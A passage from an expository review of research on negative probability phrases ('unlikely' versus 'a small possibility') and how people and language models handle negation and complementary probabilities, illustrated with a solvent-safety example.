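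These answers conflict under any sensible method of scoring forecasts. If A meant 40% and B meant 70%, B was more accurate, because the price did reach $20. People seem to have judged A favourably because its wording points towards what happened, and B unfavourably because "not quite certain" points away from it.

Teigen and Brun later devised a test of directionality in which people complete a sentence with a reason. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ..." by mentioning growing demand, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ..." by mentioning new oil fields. They rarely disagree about the direction of a phrase, even when they disagree widely about the probability it conveys.

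*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in total. The first used a version of this test. Each of 301 British residents translated a phrase into a percentage and chose between two endings for a flood forecast, "It is close to the river" and "It is far from the river". They also judged whether a scientist who used the phrase about a temperature rise of 3°C agreed with the other scientists in a television discussion.

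| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against flooding | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18.7% | 91% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% | 22% |

The reasons differed significantly even though the four averages did not. "The likelihood is low" was strongly negative despite containing no "not" or "un-", so deleting negations isn't enough to avoid negative directionality. "A small probability" was only weakly positive.

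Directionality is also separate from valence. "There is a chance that you will lose" is a positive phrase about a bad outcome. A reader has to combine the phrase with the outcome to know which way an assessment leans. The safety officer's two drafts, "likely safe" and "unlikely to cause harm", both lean towards no harm, the first by affirming safety and the second by playing down harm. "There is a small chance that the solvent will harm workers" would lean towards harm.

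### Different conclusions from the same probability

Several organisations require negative phrases for low probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "unlikely" for anything below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. According to Juanchich and colleagues, the European food safety authority, NATO and the American accounting standards board have similar rules. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave language models a range of phrases with the same extremes as the IPCC's scale.

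The rule may not be harmless even if "unlikely" and "a small possibility" stand for the same number, because readers also draw conclusions about the experts from the wording. In the second experiment, with 481 people, 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Readers took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility" (23.9% against 19.4%), so a lower perceived probability can't explain the difference.

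People often use negative phrases to contradict someone. In earlier work that Juanchich and colleagues cite, speakers tended to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, and as "a chance" after hearing an estimate of 10%. A listener who hears "unlikely" therefore has some reason to suspect that someone else gave a higher estimate. This is another example of the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe. The inference would be sensible in a television debate, but not in an official report that must use "unlikely" for every chance between 10% and 33%.

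The effect also appeared in a third experiment, which involved no debate. In it, 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast. They gave higher estimates when the forecast used "a small possibility" than when it used "unlikely". The difference was large for a temperature rise in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) and small for a fall in rainfall in Africa (0.21). People also thought the "unlikely" forecast about temperature rested on weaker evidence, but the difference for rainfall was not statistically significant.

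A fourth experiment, with 497 people, used wording closer to the officer's two drafts. It compared statements such as "a rise of more than 2°C is unlikely" with "a rise of less than 2°C is likely". Readers expected more scientists to agree with the "likely" version and thought it was based on better evidence. By analogy, "likely safe" might sound better supported than "unlikely to cause harm", although both suggest that harm probably won't occur.

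However, rephrasing a forecast with "likely" does not always increase perceived agreement among scientists. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read one of four statements from the IPCC about warming of 3°C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree. The average estimate was 42 among those who read that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C, and 40 among those who read that it was "likely" that warming would not reach 3°C. It was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The "likely" statement contained a "not", which may be why it did not produce a higher estimate than "unlikely".

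Another possible explanation is that people who expect severe warming hear "unlikely to reach 3°C" as reassurance, reject it, and assume that most scientists would reject it too. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, gives this some support. For temperature, the wording affected perceived consensus and evidence when the forecast came from a low-emissions scenario, which had less warming than people expected, but not when it came from a high-emissions scenario. If this explanation is right, how much "unlikely to cause harm" reduces trust in an assessment may depend on how dangerous the reader already thinks solvents are.

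The evidence is mixed on whether wording affects concern. In the fifth experiment, average concern about warming ranged from 2.64 to 2.80 on a four-point scale, with no significant difference between the wordings. One participant remarked that the negative version could itself be alarming because it sounded like a denial of how serious things were. In the sixth experiment, "a small probability" produced more concern than "unlikely" for both temperature and winter rainfall.

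"Unlikely" also makes people think of extreme amounts. When participants in the second experiment completed a sentence about how far the sea was "unlikely" to rise, 60% chose a value that none of the climate models on the graph had produced, compared with 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility". Most participants could read the graph, and those who answered every question about it correctly chose extreme values just as often as the others. So a toxicologist who writes that an injury rate of 2% is "unlikely" may leave readers thinking that no data support that rate, when she meant that some do.

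Directionality can also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate an area when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability", although the risk was the same. Teigen and Brun found that people would advise a patient to try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain".

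Low percentages mostly have the same effect as positive phrases. In the fifth climate experiment, 79% of those who read "a 10–33% probability" said it drew attention to the possibility that warming would reach 3°C, compared with 34% of those who read "unlikely". Replacing a low number with the prescribed word can therefore reverse the direction of a forecast. In experiments with a fictional financial adviser, people were more pessimistic about a share that was "unlikely" to rise than about one given an equivalent low percentage chance of rising. They took "unlikely" as advice not to buy, which helps to explain their decisions. When the share rose after all, the adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given a low percentage, and when it didn't rise, he gained more. With high probabilities, where "likely" and "70%" both draw attention to a rise, the choice between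 words and numbers made no difference to credibility.

Framing can also affect how people respond to exact numbers. Patients may feel better about an operation with 98% survival than about one with 2% mortality, which is equivalent. Psychologists call this attribute framing, and the lean and fatty beef in Sher and McKenzie's work is another example. Teigen notes that a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds more alarming than an 80% chance of no pandemic. Because readers are given the number, those who react differently to the two wordings may understand the probability correctly but judge the same risk differently.

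### When the inferred number changes

In the studies so far, people drew different conclusions from phrases that they translated into roughly equal numbers, but wording sometimes changes the numbers too. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed data from 223 people who had read sentences from an IPCC report and given a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability its authors had in mind. It compared "very likely" with "very unlikely", which mean above 90% and below 10% on the IPCC's scale.

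Without a numerical guide, the average best estimate was 80.9% for "very likely" and 34.8% for "very unlikely". If readers had treated the phrases as mirror images, the second figure would have been 19.1%. For the solvent, these averages would imply a 19% chance of injury if an injury-free year were described as "very likely", but a 35% chance if injury were described as "very unlikely". When each sentence included the IPCC's numerical range, the averages were 82.8% and 29.8%, which is closer to mirror images but still not symmetrical.

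Readers also disagreed more about "very unlikely". Estimates nearer the middle of the scale naturally vary somewhat more, because there is room to err on both sides, but agreement about the negative phrase was still lower after the statistical model accounted for this. The first climate experiment fits this finding, with standard deviations of 13.3 percentage points for "unlikely" and 9.3 for "a small possibility".

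The sentences themselves may explain part of the gap. The two phrases mostly appeared in different statements, and some of those with "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Smithson and colleagues suspected that the double negatives had confused people, and proposed a new experiment that would vary the phrase and the event separately, much like the four-way comparison of polarity and valence. But in a longer version of the analysis, they found a similar pattern for "likely" and "unlikely", and again when people translated the phrases without a surrounding sentence, so double negatives can't explain the whole gap. They may still have made it larger, since readers in the climate experiments put plain "unlikely" at only 19% to 24%.

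Negative phrases can also lower an estimate when two experts use them. Mislavsky and Gaertig found that people were more convinced an event would happen when two advisers called it "rather likely" than when one did, and less convinced when two called it "rather unlikely" than when one did. They attributed this to the first phrase meaning more than 50% and the second less. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, suspected directionality instead. To test this, they added a positive phrase with a lower probability, "a chance" (41.7% on average), and a negative phrase with a higher one, "not completely certain" (52.1%).

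In their first study, 597 people rated how likely a share was to rise, on a scale from 1 to 10, after hearing one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst repeated it. The average rating rose from 5.91 to 6.77 when the forecast used "a chance" and fell from 5.49 to 4.97 when it used "not completely certain". The direction of the phrase mattered more than its probability. Repeating a percentage range raised the rating by about half a point, whether the range was 30–40% or 60–70%.

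A later study with 920 people used percentages and two analysts who chose different phrases.

| What the two analysts said | Average of the separate estimates | Estimate from both together |
|---|---|---|
| "A chance" and "rather likely" | 50.3% | 54.3% |
| "Rather unlikely" and "not quite certain" | 39.6% | 33.2% |
| "30–40%" and "60–70%" | 47.8% | 49.9% |

Different people gave the separate and the combined estimates, so nobody was adjusting an earlier answer. The positive pair raised the estimate by 4 points and the negative pair lowered it by 6.4.

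It is hard to say whether this is a mistake. Suppose two analysts have independent evidence, and each puts the chance of a rise at 42%. If the chance was 50% beforehand, both found evidence against a rise, and combining their evidence should lower the estimate to about 34%. If it was 20% beforehand, both found evidence for a rise, and the combined estimate should be about 68%. A listener who hears "a chance" as a sign that the speaker started from a lower figure could therefore be right to raise her estimate. But if both analysts relied on the same data, the second forecast adds little, and she should barely change her estimate.

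A company might ask two language models to review the solvent. These experiments suggest that if both write "unlikely to cause harm", the safety officer will infer a lower risk than she would from one review, and that if both write "a small chance of harm", she will probably infer a higher one. The experiments concerned share prices, so the size of the effect could differ for injuries. The second review should change her estimate only if it draws on evidence or reasoning that the first one lacked.

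## Whether language models take in the word "not"

A model that overlooks the word "not" would give two answers that don't add up to 100%. Early language models often overlooked it. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, had several models complete pairs such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". BERT, which handled negation best, chose "fly" both times. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger models in two open families ignored negation more than smaller ones did, and that only models trained to follow instructions did better than chance at drawing conclusions from negated sentences. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, tested open models on 381,300 true and false sentences such as "Bills are never part of birds", and concluded that the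 models relied on superficial cues when a sentence contained a negation. But models could learn the word. After Kassner and Schütze trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly, with or without "not".

Recent models pass some tests of negation perfectly but fail others. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on logic puzzles, and the model applied "not" correctly every time. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and in about 40% of cases the model gave the same answer as it had without the "not".

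### Repeating the original answer

Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks, two on facts, two on logical reasoning and two on pictures. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", producing questions such as "What is by no means the capital of India?" A language model then checked the negated questions and rejected 17% of them, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. This left 105,048 pairs.

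Eight models answered the two questions of each pair in separate queries. The researchers counted repetitions only where the original answer was correct. On average, the models repeated that answer in between 37% (Gemma 3 27B) and 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models repeated the original answer less often (61%, 53% and 37% from smallest to largest), the opposite of the trend that Truong and colleagues found in older models. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

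The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied by model. This is odd, because a model that is confident Madrid is the capital of Spain should be able to avoid saying Madrid.

The models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country will usually be right about Spain but wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases where the correct answer to the original question was also the model's favoured answer with cases where it wasn't. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the two answers matched.

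### What "not" does inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one word's position to another, and neurons then transform the information at each position. The model predicts the next word from the information at the last position of the prompt. To trace the effect of "not", Yoon and colleagues ran a model on both questions of a pair and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, and at first they studied only cases where it had correctly changed its answer.

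In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, this information moves from these and other words to the last position. Very little of it goes directly from "not" to the last position.

At the last position, the word "not" produces much the same change in the model's activations whatever the question is about. The changes had an average similarity of 0.85 to their mean, where 1 means an identical direction. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the last position, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal therefore seems to mark the question as negated for later layers, without specifying a new answer. The evidence is weaker for other model families. At the layer used for comparison, subtracting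 the signal raised the share of original answers from 1% to 12% in a Qwen model and had almost no effect in a Llama model.

Three things then change in the later layers. Some attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" now attend to it less. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. Certain neurons also raise the scores of particular candidates, such as "Paris". These tend to be the same candidates even when the original answer is different, so the neurons can also raise the score of the wrong answer.

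This process has no step that rules out "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues contrast it with the two-step account of how people understand negation.

When the model repeated its original answer to the negated question, the same changes occurred but were smaller. When the model succeeded, one attention head in Gemma 3 12B gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original question and 9% in the negated one. When it failed, the figures were 38% and 17%. Doubling the changes in 256 of the neurons made the model abandon its repeated answer in 41% of failures. The researchers did not find that these attention heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failures, so the cause of the correlation between confidence and repetition has not been demonstrated.

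Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a different explanation of the failures. They gave six open models 648 pairs of sentences to complete, with negated versions such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". The models preferred the correct completion for only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, and wrote things like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". But in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds towards the correct completion. For example, "not" might reduce a model's preference for "bird" over "dog" from 50:1 to 3:1 (invented figures), but the model would still write "bird".

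According to Zhou and colleagues, models handle "not gas" mostly by representing the remaining alternatives, such as "solid", and to a lesser extent by suppressing "gas". Attention heads in the middle-to-late layers then push the answer back towards words that usually go with "gas". Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to a competing process rather than to a correction that is too weak, which is Yoon and colleagues' explanation. Both explanations could be right, and both groups found that "not" affects the model's internal processing even when the answer looks as if the model had ignored it.

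### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The "not" has lowered Madrid by 2 and raised Paris by 1, but Madrid still scores higher. The method multiplies both changes by the smallest factor that puts Paris as far ahead as Madrid originally was, which is 4 points. That factor is 8/3, so the target scores are 4.67 for Madrid and 8.67 for Paris. Training moves the model's scores towards these targets and penalizes changes to its answers to ordinary questions. The correction is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer, because that answer had a bigger lead.

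The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on questions from one factual benchmark. Repetition fell from 42% to 3% on new questions from that benchmark, and from 53% to 15% on the other five. Accuracy on the original questions and scores on general tests barely changed.

Simpler methods also reduced repetition, but had side effects. Training the model on examples of acceptable alternatives made it rely on a handful of replies, and its most common answer in each category made up about 92% of its answers on the training benchmark. Penalising the original answer directly often led the model to answer with the wrong kind of thing.

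### An odd question with many right answers

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because almost anything is a correct answer, and a person might assume that the "not" was a typing error. Some of the repetition may come from models also treating the "not" as a mistake and answering the question without it. The language model that checked the questions had instructions not to reject them for being unusual or for having many right answers. Yoon and colleagues did not compare the models with people, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that people also have more trouble with negations that nobody would naturally use.

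The repetition rates of 37% to 71% probably overstate how often models would overlook "not" in a request for a probability. "What is the probability that the solvent will not injure a worker?" is an ordinary question, and only one answer is consistent with the model's estimate of harm. The model can find that answer by subtracting its estimate from 100%, without having to search for a replacement among thousands of cities.

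Repeating the same answer to a negated question isn't always a mistake when the answer is a probability. A model that puts the chance of injury at 50% should also put the chance of no injury at 50%. Training that pushes a model away from its original answer, and pushes harder when the model is confident, would be wrong in this case. Yoon and colleagues did not test their method on probabilities, and its success with capitals is no reason to expect it to make a model's probabilities more coherent.

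### Drawing conclusions from "probably"

The safety officer might also give a model a written assessment and ask what follows from it. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested this kind of inference on sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". They generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates and gave them to 29 models. In one prompt, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the question is whether he might be there. The correct answer is "Yes", because whatever is probable is also possible.

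Some of the conclusions don't follow. Savir and Ashwin may each be likely to come to the party even though it's unlikely that both will. If each independently has a 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%. For the same reason, the solvent in the earlier factory example was probably safe for each worker but not for the workforce as a whole.

Each conclusion appeared in a plain question, such as "Is it true that ...?", and in a negated one, such as "Is it false that ...?" If the conclusion follows, the correct answer is "Yes" to the plain question and "No" to the negated one. These answers are reversed if it doesn't follow. The table shows the accuracy of three models in the four situations.

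| Conclusion | Question | Correct answer | Qwen 3 0.6B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Plain | Yes | 99.7% | 45.0% | 97.7% |
| Follows | Negated | No | 16.0% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| Does not follow | Plain | No | 3.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Does not follow | Negated | Yes | 87.8% | 1.6% | 37.2% |

Negating the question lowers Qwen 3 0.6B's accuracy by 84 points on conclusions that follow and raises it by 85 points on conclusions that don't. The simplest explanation is that this small model answers "Yes" to nearly everything. A researcher who tested it only on conclusions that follow would see just the drop and might conclude that it can't understand negation. Gemma 4 E2B prefers "No", so negation appears to help it on conclusions that follow and sharply lower its accuracy on those that don't.

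Average accuracy hides such preferences. Qwen 3 0.6B got 54.8% of all answers right, which looks slightly better than guessing. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy where "Yes" is correct or its accuracy where "No" is correct, whichever was lower. Each of these accuracies is the average of two rows of the table. Qwen 3 0.6B's are 93.8% and 9.5%, so it scores 9.5%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%.

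Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 31B did best with 67.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 64.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%. The preferences did not depend on negation. When the researchers recalculated the score from the plain questions alone, only ten models were above 50%, and the most biased models still came last. The models might have done better if they had worked through each problem, because the researchers turned off reasoning or set it to its lowest level wherever they could, and read only the first word of the reply.

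The older benchmark by García-Ferrero and colleagues contains an even clearer example. LLaMA 65B correctly judged 3.1% of false negated sentences and 99.3% of true ones, because it answered "True" to almost everything. Flan-T5 correctly judged 96.1% of the false negated sentences but only 6.2% of the true ones. Unlike LLaMA, it was accurate on both true and false affirmative sentences, so it seems to have treated negation itself as a sign that a sentence was false. Flan-T5 would therefore have scored far above LLaMA on a test containing only false negated sentences, and far below it on one containing only true negated sentences.

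### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues also compared questions that differed only in how they expressed the negation, such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" Average accuracy was 52.3% with the negative adjective and 33.6% with "not". Gemma 4 12B had the largest gap, falling from 77.6% to 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Four models, all small, did slightly better with "not".

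Gemma 4 12B's accuracy of 13.7% on a yes/no test is too low to result from confusion, since a confused model would get about half the answers right. The model was systematically giving the opposite of the answer that the researchers counted as correct. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that Madrid is in Spain?" invites agreement, and most people would answer "Yes". The benchmark counts "No" as correct because, read literally, the question asks whether it is incorrect that Madrid is in Spain. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The 64 points may therefore measure how often models take the question in its ordinary sense more than how badly they process "not".

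This reading also fits the accuracy of only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?", another common way to invite agreement. But "Is it not probable that ...?" also contains "not" and could also be rhetorical, and accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as on "Is it false that ...?". So the word "not" alone doesn't cause the sharp drop in accuracy, but rhetorical phrasing doesn't fully explain it either.

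If the safety officer asks "Isn't this solvent safe?", the wording invites agreement, whereas "What is the probability that this solvent is not safe?" is hard to read as rhetorical. The gaps Hasan and colleagues found are weak evidence of how a model would answer the second question.

### Following a stated meaning of "not"

"Not" can have different meanings in different sets of rules. Suppose a plant has two rules: valve A is open if valve B is not, and valve B is open if valve A is not. There are two consistent possibilities, one with only A open and one with only B open. Whether A counts as open depends on how the reader interprets "not".

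| Reading | How it treats the rules | Is valve A open? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accepts whatever holds in at least one consistent possibility | Yes |
| Sceptical | Accepts only what holds in every consistent possibility | No |
| Well-founded | Leaves statements undefined when they depend on such a loop | Undetermined |
| Negation as failure | Takes "B is not open" as true if an attempt to prove that B is open fails | The attempt never ends |

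Bao and colleagues tested whether models can follow a reading that the prompt specifies. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, generates sets of rules, uses logic software to work out the answer under each reading, and turns the rules into English. In the main test, which used 120 sets of rules, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under all four readings. The older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% under three of them but 81% under the well-founded reading, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

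The open models also changed their answers in 54% to 67% of cases when the researchers listed the same rules in four different orders, although the order makes no logical difference. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer in 0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1%. Two of the three open models also answered "Yes" or "No" to more than 70% of the questions whose correct answer was "undetermined".

When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers on all 120 sets. They gave a definite answer only if every consistent possibility led to it, and otherwise replied that they couldn't tell. This cautious default matches none of the four readings, so a user who wants one of them has to ask for it.

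Under negation as failure, a safety review would treat even an untested solvent as safe because there is no evidence that it causes harm. A regulator might instead require positive evidence of safety. NAF-Bench suggests that the best models can distinguish between such rules if the prompt states which one applies. However, its puzzles are artificial and its main test used rule sets of a fixed size, whereas real safety files are longer and less explicit.

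Weaker models improved with help. Under the well-founded reading, the three open models scored 49% to 62% when they answered directly. They scored 74% to 95% when they translated the rules into a program and logic software worked out the answer. All three also improved when they had to state the value of each statement before answering, scoring 62% to 82%. Training on worked examples raised Gemma 3 4B from 41% to 91% on rules in the same style of wording, but did not improve its accuracy on the same rules in a more abstract style.

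### What these failures would predict for probabilities of harm

None of these experiments asked a model for a probability of harm, so the following predictions are inferences.

If a model overlooks "not" in a request for a probability, the error should be large and easy to spot. A model that puts the risk of injury at 2% and misses the "not" would also put the chance of no injury at 2%, which implies a 98% chance of injury. Its answers about no injury would cluster near 98% when it took in the "not" and near 2% when it didn't. If they all fall between 90% and 95%, something other than a missed "not" probably explains the shortfall. Researchers should therefore look at the individual answers as well as the average complement sum.

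Such errors might be more common for well-known risks. If confidence makes a model more likely to repeat itself, as it does with capitals, then the model would be more likely to make this error about a solvent with a widely published injury rate of 2% than about a new one. This is speculative, because nobody knows why confidence and repetition go together.

Researchers could also miss a correction that is too weak. Suppose adding "not" should change a model's answer from "2%" to "98%", but the model gives "98%" a token probability of 0.8 and "2%" still has 0.2. A researcher who always takes the most probable answer would see only 98%, while a user whose chatbot samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would get 2% in one conversation out of five.

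A model that favours one answer could produce a less visible fault. It might give 95% for most questions about the chance of no injury, much as it gives "Paris" for most questions about what is not a capital. If it had separately put the risk of injury from three solvents at 1%, 5% and 15%, the two probabilities for each solvent would add up to 96%, 100% and 110%. The average would be 102%, which looks almost coherent. The researcher would find the fault only by checking whether the chance of no injury falls as the chance of injury rises across solvents.

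A preference for "Yes" or "No" matters most when a researcher reads the probability off the token "Yes". Suppose a model's underlying estimate of the risk is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and a preference for "Yes" adds 1 to the log-odds of that token whatever the question. For "Will the solvent injure a worker?", the log-odds of "Yes" are then −2.94 + 1 = −1.94, or 12.5%. For "Will the solvent injure no worker?", they are 2.94 + 1 = 3.94, or 98.1%. The two probabilities add up to 110.6%, and the implied chances of injury, 12.5% and 1.9%, fall on opposite sides of the officer's 5% limit. In this simple model, the researcher can remove the preference by subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result, which gives (−1.94 − 3.94) / 2 = −2.94, the original 5%.

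A written percentage doesn't contain the word "Yes", so this bias may not affect the numbers the officer sees. It might still appear as the tendency to agree listed in the earlier table of faults.

Reasoning before answering should reduce most of these errors. A model that first writes "the chance of injury is about 3%" can subtract to get 97% for no injury, instead of relying on the word "not" to produce the right number. Its two answers could still fail to add up to 100%, but only if it estimated the risk differently in the two conversations or subtracted incorrectly.

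## Whether the probabilities of harm and of no harm add up to one

A model that interprets "not" correctly can still give probabilities of harm and no harm that don't add up to 100% if it estimates the risk differently each time. People also give probabilities that don't add up, although theirs often total about 100% when there are only two outcomes.

### Complement sums in people

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

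P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Swapping A and B gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), and the two fractions add up to 1 whatever the amounts of support are. The theory therefore predicts a complement sum of 1 whenever there are only two outcomes, and many experiments have found sums close to that. With three or more outcomes, people's totals often come out far above 100%.

Wording still matters in this theory, because a more detailed description gets more support. Suppose "the solvent injures a worker" has 5 units of support and "the solvent injures no worker" has 95, so a person puts the chance of injury at 5%. If the question instead mentions "burns, breathing trouble, liver damage or any other injury", support for injury might rise to 10, and the judged chance would become 10/105, or 9.5%. Someone who answers this longer question and then the short question about no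 injury gives 9.5% and 95%, which add up to 104.5%. The extra 4.5% comes from listing the injuries, not from negation.

Asking people for numbers may itself make their probabilities add up to one. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, pointed out that anyone who gives one of two outcomes 30% knows that 70% is left for the other. He therefore had 440 students judge short scenarios, some in percentages and others with one of eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain". In one scenario, two finalists were competing for a political award, and students read either that both were strong candidates or that both were weak.

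Windschitl scored every answer from 0 to 10, so percentages for the two finalists should total 10. They totalled 9.9 for the weak pair and 10.5 for the strong pair, while the phrases totalled 10.3 and 12.4. Phrases have no correct total, since "quite likely" has no exact value, but the rise from 10.3 to 12.4 means that the students could become more confident in one finalist without losing as much confidence in the other. The difference between phrases and percentages was much smaller in another scenario with two outcomes, where the total rose by 0.7 with phrases and by 0.5 with percentages. With three or four outcomes, even the percentages totalled between 115% and 132%.

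Percentages can also fail to add up to 100% when people learn about the two outcomes separately. Windschitl describes an experiment by McKenzie in which people learned to diagnose two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. One group learned which symptoms distinguished the diseases, and a second group learned the symptoms of each disease separately. Everyone then estimated the chance of each disease for patients who had exactly one of them. The second group's percentages tended to total more than 100% when the symptoms fitted both diseases and less than 100% when they fitted neither. A language model might make a similar mistake if it drew on accident reports when asked about injury but on clean test results when asked about no injury.

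The largest departures from 100% come from a study of the 2020 American election. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, asked people to estimate the chance that Donald Trump would win a certain state and the chance that Joe Biden would. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, added the two answers for 553 of these participants. The sums differed from 100% by an average of 24.8 points, even though the questions appeared close together.

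Huang and colleagues report that people systematically overestimated probabilities, rather than making random errors in both directions, which could also produce an average miss of this kind. Another calculation by Imannezhad and colleagues points to overestimation. The probabilities of the four possible results for a pair of states, such as Trump winning both, should total 100%, but people's totals were off by 125 points on average. Probabilities can't be negative, so a total can fall short by at most 100 points, and any larger miss must be an overestimate.

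The alternative to "Trump wins Ohio" was "Biden wins Ohio", so neither question contained a negation. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, people's two probabilities generally add up to nearly 100% when the negation is explicit and the task is transparent. The election results therefore count against the claim that people are coherent whenever there are two outcomes, but not against the narrower claim that they are coherent about an event and its explicit negation.

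### How answers can add up and still be wrong

The Bayesian sampler theory shows why a complement sum of 1 is weak evidence that either answer is right. In this theory, a person estimates a probability by thinking of a few cases and counting how many include the event. Because a few cases are weak evidence, she combines the count with a prior, which is her expectation before thinking of any cases.

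Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the person's underlying probability of the event, N the number of cases she calls to mind, and x the number that include the event. A symmetric prior of strength b works like 2b additional cases, half with the event and half without. Her estimate is then

(x + b) / (N + 2b).

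Over many repetitions x averages Np, so her estimate averages

(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

If the underlying chance that the solvent injures someone is 2%, and she samples ten cases with a prior of strength 1, her average estimate for injury is (0.2 + 1) / 12, or 10%. The underlying chance of no injury is 98%, and her average estimate for it is (9.8 + 1) / 12, or 90%. The two estimates add up to 100%, but both imply a 10% risk of injury, five times the underlying risk.

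The two probabilities add up to one for any values of p, N and b, because their numerators, Np + b and N(1 − p) + b, add up to the denominator, N + 2b. The prior raises the smaller probability by as much as it lowers the larger one. Taking more samples reduces this distortion slowly. With an underlying risk of 2%, the person needs more than 30 cases before her average estimate falls below the safety officer's limit of 5%.

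Single pairs of answers vary around this average. When she samples ten cases, she finds no injury about 82% of the time and estimates the risk at 1/12, or 8.3%. About 17% of the time she finds one injury and estimates the risk at 16.7%. If she draws a new sample for the question about no injury, her two answers will add up to 91.7% or 108.3% in about a quarter of attempts, by chance alone. A researcher who sees one such sum shouldn't conclude that the negation caused it.

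The distortion becomes visible when there are three outcomes. If the questions ask separately about serious injury, minor injury only and no injury, the prior adds b to each of the three numerators, and the estimates sum to (N + 3b) / (N + 2b) on average. With the same numbers, this is 13/12, or 108%. Windschitl's students also gave percentages that added up to more than 100% when there were three outcomes.

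A rival theory, in which people sometimes misread the cases they remember, can produce the same averages, so we can't distinguish the two theories by adding the probabilities of harm and no harm. For example, a person who misreads one case in twelve will also estimate a 2% risk at 10% on average.

### Early tests of language models

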